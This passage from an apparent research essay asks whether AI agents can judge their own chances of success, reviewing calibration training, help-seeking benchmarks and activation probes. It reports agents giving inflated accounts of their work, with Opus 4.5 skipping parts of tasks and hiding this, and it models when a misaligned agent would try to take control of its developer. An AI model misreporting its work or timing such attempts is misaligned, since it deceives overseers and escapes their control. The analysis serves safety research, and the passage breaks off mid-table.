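In the first, the agent learned from recorded attempts without acting itself. In WebShop, a simulated online store, training without a calibration term raised AUROC from 0.502 to 0.559. Six versions with a calibration term reached 0.82 to 0.88. One of them used the improper reward 1 − |c − Y|, which can still produce a good AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates.

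This is weaker evidence than it seems that task-only reward fails to teach self-judgment. The "task" reward rewarded the agent for copying the recorded action, so the agent never experienced success or failure of its own. Only 56% of its outputs contained a readable estimate, and the study counted the others as 50%, which lowers the AUROC of an agent that ranks tasks well but often omits the estimate. The test data also contained only about 20 successes.

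The second kind of training, in a simulated household called ALFWorld, is more informative because the agent learned from its own results. A control version earned rewards for success and for stating an estimate in the right format, but not for the estimate's accuracy. The table compares the control with two of the four calibrated versions. AUROC covers the first three steps, and the two error measures cover all steps.

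| Training | Tasks completed | Average estimate | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 47.5% | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.689 |
| Success and format | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.708 |
| With Brier reward and a bonus for estimates near 50% | 19.4% | 16.1% | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.761 |
| With Brier reward and a bonus for varied estimates | 18.9% | 8.5% | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.790 |

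After training, the control agent was as badly calibrated as before, and its small gain in AUROC could easily be chance. The experiment shows that practice with task-only reward does not by itself fix an agent's estimates. But the agent did not get better at the tasks either, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that became much more skilled would also learn to judge itself.

The calibrated agents' large drop in error is also less impressive than it looks because, as Hathidara notes, much of it came from learning how common failure was. Failed attempts take more steps than successful ones, so only about 5.7% of all steps belong to attempts that succeed. An agent that always estimated its chance of success at 5.7% would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, almost as good as the trained agents'.

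Part of the remaining overconfidence probably came from the reward. Because of the bonus for estimates near 50%, an agent whose true chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4 rather than p. When the true chance is 5.7%, this formula gives 18%, close to the 16% the agent stated on average.

The gains in AUROC are better evidence of learning. Before training, 49% of the early steps on which the agent was most confident (the top 10%) came from successful attempts. The four calibrated versions raised this to between 56% and 66% without completing noticeably fewer tasks.

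Hathidara then separated the ability to predict which tasks the agent will fail from the ability to tell which of several attempts at the same task is failing, because AUROC can mix the two. The improvement was mostly in the first ability. In a small check before training, the agent's opening estimate was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks when it always chose its most likely words. After training, its opening estimates separated easier tasks from harder ones. But on attempts at the same task, its early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, with no detectable improvement. An agent like this could decline tasks it was very likely to fail, but it would have trouble noticing when an attempt at a more promising task was failing.

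In a second simulation, TextWorld, the calibrated agent did get better at comparing attempts at the same task during the first few steps. There was no gain when measured over the full attempt, and a control experiment did not establish that the calibration reward had caused the early gain. In a version of the household experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a difference that could be due to chance. Live training in WebShop was uninformative because the agent completed fewer than 2% of its tasks.

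The models were small and were tested in simulated text environments. Each version trained on live tasks had only one training run, so different random choices during training might have changed which version did best. The results are reasonable evidence that a calibration reward can improve an agent's estimates on multi-step tasks, but weak evidence about how well it would work in the largest models on tasks lasting hours or days.

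### When failure has a real cost

None of these experiments both let an agent decline tasks and penalized it for failing tasks it accepted. They are evidence against the idea that reward for success alone teaches self-judgment, but they do not test the optimists' main argument, which depends on failure being worse than declining.

A result from Tan and colleagues suggests that such costs could teach the same thing as a calibration reward. Recall the scoring rule that pays 1 for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and −t / (1 − t) for a mistake. Suppose a model faces this rule with many different values of t, and answers whenever its estimate c is higher than t. If each value of t has weight 2(1 − t), which makes small penalties more common than large ones, the average reward is

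- 1 − (1 − c)² if the model's answer is right
- −c² if it is wrong.

This is exactly the RLCR reward. For example, a model that gives an estimate of 70% earns 0.91 if it is right and loses 0.49 if it is wrong. An agent that works under widely varying penalties and chooses tasks according to its estimates therefore has the same incentive to be accurate as one that earns a calibration reward. But it may never have to state a number, so it could learn to choose well while its stated estimates remained poor.

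An agent could learn more slowly from the consequences of its choices than from a calibration reward, though. When it declines a task, it usually doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded, whereas a calibration reward scores its estimate on every attempt. An agent that almost never declines also has few chances to learn that declining can earn more reward, just as a model that almost never estimates 30% is slow to learn when 30% is right. Developers could reduce both problems by sometimes reversing the agent's decision to attempt or decline a task.

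## Do buyers and benchmarks reward agents that ask for help?

The commercial part of the optimistic argument is that customers want agents that know when to ask for help, so developers will train agents to judge their own chances of success. But an agent can have three reasons to ask. It may lack information that only the user has, such as which of two reports with the same name to send. It may lack permission to do something, such as permanently delete one of those reports. Or it may have the information and permission it needs but still be unlikely to succeed.

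An agent may ask for help because it lacks information, needs permission, or has a low chance of success. Only the last reason requires it to judge its own ability. Even the most skilled agent would have to ask which report the user meant if the request is unclear, and an agent that is certain it can delete a file may still need approval. Because an agent can ask about missing facts and permissions without estimating its chances of success, demand for agents that do so is weaker evidence than it seems that capability training will teach them to make such estimates.

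### Asking for missing information

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, withholds information that agents need and measures whether they ask for it. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs and half are database queries. Experts took tasks from existing benchmarks and added three to five "blockers" to each, which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In one database task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but nothing defines "quick". The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, which gives the answer if the question addresses a specific blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

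Most blockers appear only after work begins. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, penalizes both silence and needless questions. It combines precision, the share of questions that address a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers the agent asks about:

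Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that never asks scores zero. If a task has five blockers and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that finds the same four by asking four questions scores 89%.

The table shows how four models did in April. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three tries.

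| Model | Queries solved: told everything | Must ask | Ask-F1 | Repairs solved: told everything | Must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

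The collapse happens partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. If a task had four blockers and an agent had an independent 61% chance of asking about each, it would ask about all four 14% of the time in one try and 36% of the time in at least one of three tries. That is close to Claude's result on the database queries.

The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude detected more of what was missing but did not always act on it.

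We can learn little from these results about whether agents can judge their own chances of success. Scale AI's researchers chose tasks that leading models could usually solve when they had all the information, which removed most of the cases where an agent should doubt its skill. They also made sure no agent could guess or look up the missing answers. An agent must recognize that more searching won't help, which takes some judgment about its own limits, but the right decision is the same for every agent. If an agent told the simulated colleague that it would probably fail and asked somebody to take over, it would get the reply "irrelevant question" and its precision score would fall.

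The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to ask better questions. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a new blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On a task with four blockers, finding one added 0.55 to the reward, so asking a question increased the expected reward if it had more than about a 15% chance of addressing a new blocker.

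Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved on tasks the model had not seen. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software repairs, and vice versa. This is good evidence that developers can teach agents to ask for help by directly rewarding them for asking. But the reward did not depend on whether the task succeeded or on any estimate of success, so the experiment does not show that the model learned to predict its own failures.

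Newer models do much better. On the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. (Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original paper, so the leaderboard's scores are best compared only with one another.) Progress was uneven, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, below the older GPT-5.5's 40%. Developers may have trained on similar problems, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Still, the gains suggest that agents can quickly learn to notice missing information.

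### Asking for permission

Whether an agent has permission to act depends on what the user wants and how much harm a mistake would do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Under that instruction, moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is a reasonable step, but deleting it permanently is not.

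The benchmark has 156 such scenarios. For each, a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see it. Ten models judged every scenario five times, and Pochampally compared their choices with the majority view of three computer science students.

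The models agreed with the students 51% to 73% of the time. But a simple keyword rule agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high score can mean little. The rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of them.

All the models became far less willing to act when the user had not requested the action. Most also became more cautious when a mistake would be damaging or permanent. These features change L, the loss from failure, in the formula for the action threshold. An agent can read L from the situation, but to judge its own ability it has to estimate p, its chance of success.

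A company can also avoid the estimate by telling its agents to ask before any permanent deletion. Pochampally gave three of the models written rules like this one, and they made the right choice 97% to 100% of the time. Customers who worry about agents overstepping may therefore get most of what they want from clear rules.

But models that choose well in a test may ask less often when they carry out a task. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked the user less often than when they judged a proposed action, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the tasks also hid the proposed action and did not mention permission. A buyer who relied on the judgment test alone would expect a much more cautious agent than the one seen in these tasks.

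### What makes deployed agents stop

Records of real use show the same emphasis on information and permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and the most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
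|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of these is a low chance of success, and everything else makes up only 8%. The largest group may include some cases of doubt, since an agent might offer a choice because it can't tell which approach will work. But it might also offer one because the choice depends on the user's taste.

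Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary of the research by the software company Cosmic. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

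Complex tasks also involve more decisions and more gaps in the instructions, so an agent would ask more questions about them even if it never assessed its own ability. A better test would randomly leave some of the agent's questions unanswered, make it continue, and check whether it failed more often at the points where it had stopped to ask.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. That supports the optimists' claim that developers respond to the need for agents that ask for help, although ambiguity concerns missing information rather than an agent's chances of success.

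### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Developers also compete for high scores on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares a model that says when it is unsure with an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Suppose each model faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 60, and would have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

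The honest model answers 60 questions correctly, responds "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60. The guessing model gets about ten more right and scores 70, with 30 wrong answers. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 40 and the honest one would still score 60. The two would tie if the deduction were a third of a point.

Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that mark every answer either right or wrong, including SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

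Since then, benchmark publishers have mostly added new measures and left the old scoring in place. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that publishes its leaderboards, lists HiL-Bench alongside more than a dozen other benchmarks that mostly rank models by a single performance score. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, has stopped adding new models and now offers a separate reliability dashboard covering consistency, robustness and safety. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that additional tests won't solve the problem as long as the most prominent ones still reward guessing.

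Even HiL-Bench appears to rank models by the share of tasks they solve in at least one of three tries. Needless questions don't lower a model's rank on this measure, and neither do failed attempts at a task it solves on another try. An agent with an independent 30% chance of success on each try would score 66%, although 70% of its attempts would fail. A customer who has to pay for and check every attempt would find the agent much less reliable.

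### What a forecast of failure is worth

Customers with expensive work have a stronger reason to want success estimates than benchmark developers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

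Suppose each success at a two-to-four-hour task saves a researcher three hours, and each failure wastes one hour of checking. Giving agents 100 such tasks, of which they complete 46, saves 46 × 3 − 54 × 1 = 84 hours. If the researchers knew in advance which tasks would fail and did those themselves, they would save 138 hours. If each failure wasted three hours, giving agents all 100 tasks would lose 24 hours, but researchers with a perfect forecast would still save 138.

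Failed attempts also use computing time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. Longer tasks also need human attention. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). An agent that could tell when it was going wrong might save its supervisor from having to watch for mistakes.

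But a customer can often forecast failure without asking the agent. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company could use the average success rate for each type of task as its forecast. If the rates held steady, these forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of both types they would have an AUROC of about 0.77. That is higher than any AUROC Kaddour and colleagues measured when models judged their own software repairs, although it is much easier to tell these two types of task apart than to judge whether a repair worked.

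A customer's records of past success rates can't show which of two similar coding tasks an agent will fail, so an agent that judges its own chances well could still add useful information. But the customer would have reason to pay extra for that judgment only if it predicted failures better than the records do.

### Why users may prefer fewer questions

Every question takes some of the user's time. If answering one takes five minutes and a wrong guess wastes an hour, the agent should ask only when it has more than a one-in-twelve chance of guessing wrong. Asking can waste much more time if the user is away. An agent that stops to ask a question at one in the morning may sit idle until nine, even though it could have made a reasonable guess and finished overnight.

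As agents work unattended for longer, stopping partway through to ask for help will waste more time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. An agent that works overnight would do better to ask before the user leaves, which requires it to foresee its difficulties. Customers who leave agents running for long periods therefore have reason to want good early estimates of the agent's chances of success, and to discourage later questions.

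Experienced users seem to prefer fewer routine requests for approval. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising. They let the agent work and stepped in when they saw a problem. As long as somebody is watching in this way, the agent has less need to recognize its own problems.

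Users would often rather have the agent find the answer itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the project turned out to need. But by examining the project, an agent could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

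Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. In one of their examples, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The shop's records show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the owner might not reveal this, because the owner hasn't noticed it. The agent needs to read the records, and buyers who want this initiative won't judge an agent by how often it asks.

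Developers often train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. Training on those ratings can teach a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. Paying customers may be less swayed by confidence than raters, because they eventually find out whether the work was good. But that can take weeks, and by then they may not connect a failure with the agent's confident report.

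### Buying the estimate separately

A customer who wants reliable success estimates could get them from a separate predictor instead of the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), a paper by researchers at the software company Salesforce, describes a predictor that examines a finished run and estimates the probability that the agent succeeded.

The predictor takes the probability the model gave each word as it wrote and calculates 48 features of the run, such as how uncertain the model was at the start and how much its certainty changed between steps. A simple formula weights the features and converts the total into a probability. Fitting the weights takes only a few hundred runs with known results.

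The table compares the best version of the predictor with the agent's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Test | Calibration error: agent | Predictor | AUROC: agent | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

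The predictor almost eliminated calibration error on HLE, the hardest test, perhaps largely by learning how often the agent fails there. But it was only slightly better there than the agent at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the two easier tests, the predictor improved AUROC by about 0.1, so the runs contained useful information that the agents' stated confidence didn't reflect.

This method requires the word probabilities, which not every provider reveals. It also works on finished runs, so it can help a customer decide which results to check but can't save the cost of a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same features could be calculated partway through a run, which would let a customer stop a failing attempt early.

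A separate predictor gives the customer an estimate of the agent's chances but doesn't improve the agent's own judgment of them. It would not, for example, help a misaligned agent decide whether or when to disable a monitor. That would change if developers showed the agent the predictor's scores while it worked, or used them as a calibration reward in training. Otherwise, the market for success estimates could grow while agents remained poor at judging their own chances.

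## Do agents act on what they say about their chances?

Most of the evidence so far comes from asking agents to put a number on their chances of success, but an agent may not use that number when it decides whether to go ahead. It could say 90% out of habit and still hold back, or say 60% and go ahead anyway. The estimate that guides action is the one that matters for misbehavior, and it could be more or less accurate than the stated one.

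### Do choices follow the stated number?

In the coding-contract experiment, the models estimated their chance of success on every contract and decided whether to accept it. In an appendix, Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined the rest. A rational agent's threshold can depend on how much it has already won or lost, so they fitted a separate threshold for each level of profit. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the models' decisions.

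They then calculated how much each model seemed to value money. A model whose estimate is exactly at its threshold p is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on a total profit of w dollars, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If the threshold is 75%, losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

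Risk aversion explains how a small drop in confidence can cause a large drop in attempts. Suppose a model's estimates of its chances are spread evenly between 70% and 90%. If it accepts only contracts with an estimate above 75%, it accepts three quarters of them. If every estimate then falls by ten points, it accepts only a quarter. A risk-neutral model, with a threshold of 50%, would accept every contract both times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates fell only a little, but its acceptances fell steeply, as in this example.

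A model may have a high threshold for reasons other than disliking risk, though. The instructions told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A high threshold can also correct for inflated estimates. If a model succeeds half the time when it estimates a 75% chance, and it gains a dollar for success and loses a dollar for failure, then 75% is the right threshold for it if it is risk-neutral. It would be choosing sensibly even though its estimates are overconfident.

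Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances. Part of their evidence is that each model's u rises with profit, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100%. How well a threshold fits each model's decisions is better evidence, though a model that accepts almost everything will fit a low threshold whether or not its decisions depend on its estimates. The models also gave their estimate and then their decision in a single reply, so they may have chosen the decision to match the estimate.

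*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a later experiment in which models answered a question and rated their confidence without being told that a choice would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted this decision, which supports the link that Barkan and colleagues found.

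But the ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without reasoning first, ratings on a verbal scale had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, and 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision. The probabilities the models gave to the words of their answers predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, but had no consistent advantage in predicting the decision.

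This pattern could arise simply because the models apply a threshold to their confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the word probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it was close to chance at predicting correctness. A stated estimate may partly reflect the model's readiness to go ahead, in which case it would match the model's choices even when it is a poor guide to the model's chances of success.

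### Do choices change with the stakes?

The contracts always had a dollar at stake on each side, so they could not show whether a model requires better odds when it has more to lose. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, a penalty the models were told. By the usual formula, the action threshold is 91% when a wrong answer loses ten points and 99% when it loses a hundred.

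The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of at least ten points. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and the last column shows what each model would have scored if it had applied the formula to its own stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score: own decisions | Following the formula |
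|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The models overestimated their chances, but acting on even those estimates would have prevented most of the losses. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

These results are compatible with the contract experiment, because a model can favor the tasks it rates highly and still fail to raise its threshold when the stakes rise. The models in the contract experiment also saw their own losses accumulate, while Wang and colleagues only described the penalty to theirs. Models may have a particularly strong habit of answering exam questions, since most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Wang and colleagues did not test whether agents would be equally insensitive to the stakes in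 a long task with real consequences. If they were, accurate estimates alone would not make them cautious about acts that could lead to large losses.

### What a model's internal activity reveals

Researchers can also look for a model's estimate in its activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it reads text, which represent what it has processed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded these activations after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The result is a direction, and the further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

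The researchers found the direction using trivia questions and then tested it on other subjects. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models. It compares the direction with the model's stated confidence and with a separate predictor that used only the text of the question.

| Questions | Text of the question | Stated confidence | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
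| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

On factual questions, the activations contained information about the model's chances that its stated confidence did not reflect. When models replied "I don't know", their activations lay toward the low end of the direction, so the direction also reflects something the models act on. On word problems, the direction predicted success no better than chance. A model may be able to recognize a fact it has stored but not tell whether a chain of reasoning will work.

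That could be a serious limitation for agents, whose tasks involve many steps. But Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that the activations of three small models helped predict whether the models had succeeded at tasks of up to ten turns. They averaged a model's activations at the end of each action and trained a simple formula to predict success from the result. With the largest model, the formula's AUROC was 0.81 on command-line tasks, 0.84 on database queries and 0.71 on Python problems. Predictions based on the probabilities of the model's words scored 0.63, 0.62 and 0.56.

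However, a predictor can get a high AUROC by recognizing hard tasks, even if it can't tell how a particular attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two software repairs ten times each, succeeding nine times at one and once at the other. A predictor that gives every attempt at a task the same score, based on that task's failure rate, has an AUROC of 0.9 across all 20 attempts but only 0.5 among attempts at the same task.

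They then examined large collections of repeated attempts. In one, predictions based on what the agent had done so far had an AUROC of only 0.54 among attempts at the same task after five turns, rising to 0.65 after twenty. In another, the predictions stayed at chance throughout. Predictions from activations were also weak early on. In their simulations, stopping attempts early became worthwhile only when the AUROC among attempts at the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The same doubt applies to the results of Mammen and colleagues, who had each model attempt each task once. Even calibration training did not noticeably help Hathidara's household agents tell good attempts from bad.

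### Choosing whether to answer or pass

Information that a researcher can extract from a model may not affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by changing a model's activations. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and let it abstain. They used earlier questions to calculate the difference between its activations when it was confident and when it was unsure, then added or subtracted this difference while it worked on new questions.

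The model abstained on 28.2% of questions normally, 66.5% when the researchers pushed its activations hard toward low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them hard toward high confidence. This is good evidence that the activations affected the decision. But the researchers had defined confidence as the lead of the best answer over the option to abstain, so they may partly have been adding a preference for answering.

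Gemma's activations also contained little hidden information about whether its answers were right. The best predictor built on them had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the probabilities of its answers. In this experiment, Gemma acted on its confidence, but its confidence was not very accurate.

How often the models abstained depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions when warned that some might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". One set of instructions about when to abstain had little effect on Gemma, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. The models that Wang and colleagues tested might have abstained more under different instructions.

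*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* describes the Delegate Game, a test that doesn't ask models how confident they are. A model first sees how often a teammate is right. It then answers each question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximize the number the team gets right. The researchers compare its choices with its results on the same questions in an earlier test.

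Most models were better than chance at passing on questions they would have missed, and newer and larger models tended to do better. The highest correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly before was 0.32. At that correlation, a model that knows half the answers and passes on half the questions would make the right choice 66% of the time. This may overstate the models' self-knowledge, because they could also use clues such as the length of the question.

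GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many questions themselves, while Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many. So a model that overstates its chances doesn't always act overconfidently.

### When agents oversell their work

An agent may also have a fair idea of how its work went but report that it went better. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He drew mainly on his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often used on large tasks that were hard to check.

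In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test several variations. It often skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its report. On large tasks, its reports tended to list at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and to play down what was missing. It was most likely to skip the harder parts, especially where nobody could easily tell whether it had finished. Opus 4.6 had the same problem to a lesser degree.

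Yet when Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. He takes this as a sign that it may have known "at some level", but he is unsure whether it had this in mind when it wrote the report. The question could also have prompted the agent to check its work for the first time, or hinted that the answer was no. A better test would be to ask the same question after both complete and incomplete jobs, and see whether the agent could tell them apart.

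Greenblatt suspects that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed when graders can't easily check the work. He calls this behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes mostly from learned habits and rationalization rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. In April 2026, he gave a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He expected similar behavior to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

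If he is right about the cause, the grader creates the incentive to oversell. An agent could get better at judging its work while training still rewarded it for hiding the flaws.

The debate experiments can help look for such a gap because the models wrote private notes explaining their ratings. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of debates between different models. This happened in 35% of debates between copies of the same model, but never when the copies were told their chance was exactly 50%.

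Fewer than about half of the notes contained a number to compare with the rating. Among those that did, the number and the rating disagreed in 9.4% of cases when different models debated with private ratings, 17.6% when models debated copies of themselves with private ratings, and 20.4% when they debated copies and the opponent could see the rating. Making the ratings public therefore added little disagreement. Public ratings also started at almost the same average as private ones, 63.5% compared with 64.1%.

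This suggests that bluffing explains little of the overconfidence in these debates, though the notes may not reveal everything that shaped the ratings. The models' response to a change in instructions also points to poor judgment. When the researchers told models to consider why their opponent might win, the models' confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, instead of the usual 10 or so. A model that was only bluffing would have had less reason to respond to that instruction.

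### Why the difference matters

Suppose two agents each state a 95% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and complete 51 of them. To a user, both are overconfident by 44 points, and their identical estimates don't show which tasks are more likely to fail. But the first agent is overstating its chances on 80 of the tasks. Its private estimates are accurate, at 40% for those 80 and 95% for the other 20. The second agent's private estimate is 95% for every task.

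Now suppose a failure loses nine times what a success gains, so a task is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 90%. The first agent attempts only the 20 tasks it is likely to complete and fails about one of them. The second attempts all 100 and fails 49. The first agent could therefore judge well when to hold back from misbehavior, even though its reports lead users to think it can't judge its own work.

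Both views of training could then be partly right. Agents might learn to make better choices, as the optimists expect, while rewards for appearing successful keep their stated estimates too high. Current evidence doesn't suggest that most models are like the first agent, because their choices also show limited self-knowledge and often ignore the stakes. But studies that measure only stated estimates could miss an improvement in agents' choices.

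To detect such a change, researchers would need to give agents choices with varying penalties for failure and compare those choices with separately collected estimates of the agents' chances of success. If an agent's choices consistently distinguished its successes from its failures better than its stated estimates did, overconfidence in those estimates would be poor evidence that it would misjudge an opportunity to misbehave.

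## How self-judgment would change the time that clumsy misbehavior stays visible

If some agents stay misaligned while the estimates they act on become more accurate, how long clumsy misbehavior stays visible will depend on how fast accuracy improves, how many AIs are judging their chances of success, and how much they lose by waiting.

### When a misaligned agent first acts

A hypothetical misaligned agent wants to take control of the company that built it. Its true chance of success starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a year. It acts as soon as its own estimate of that chance reaches its action threshold of 80%.

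If the agent knows its true chance of success, it acts in year 8, when its risk of failure is 20%. If it overestimates its chance by 30 points, it acts in year 5, when the risk is 50%. If progress were faster and the true chance rose by 30 points a year, the same error would bring the first attempt forward by only one year instead of three.

A failed attempt warns people, but an attempt with a 50% chance of success could also succeed, and people would then lose control three years sooner than they otherwise would have. Overconfidence helps only if the attempt fails and people use the extra time well.

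Overconfidence may also shrink as agents improve. Suppose it starts at 50 points.

| Yearly fall in overconfidence | First attempt | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
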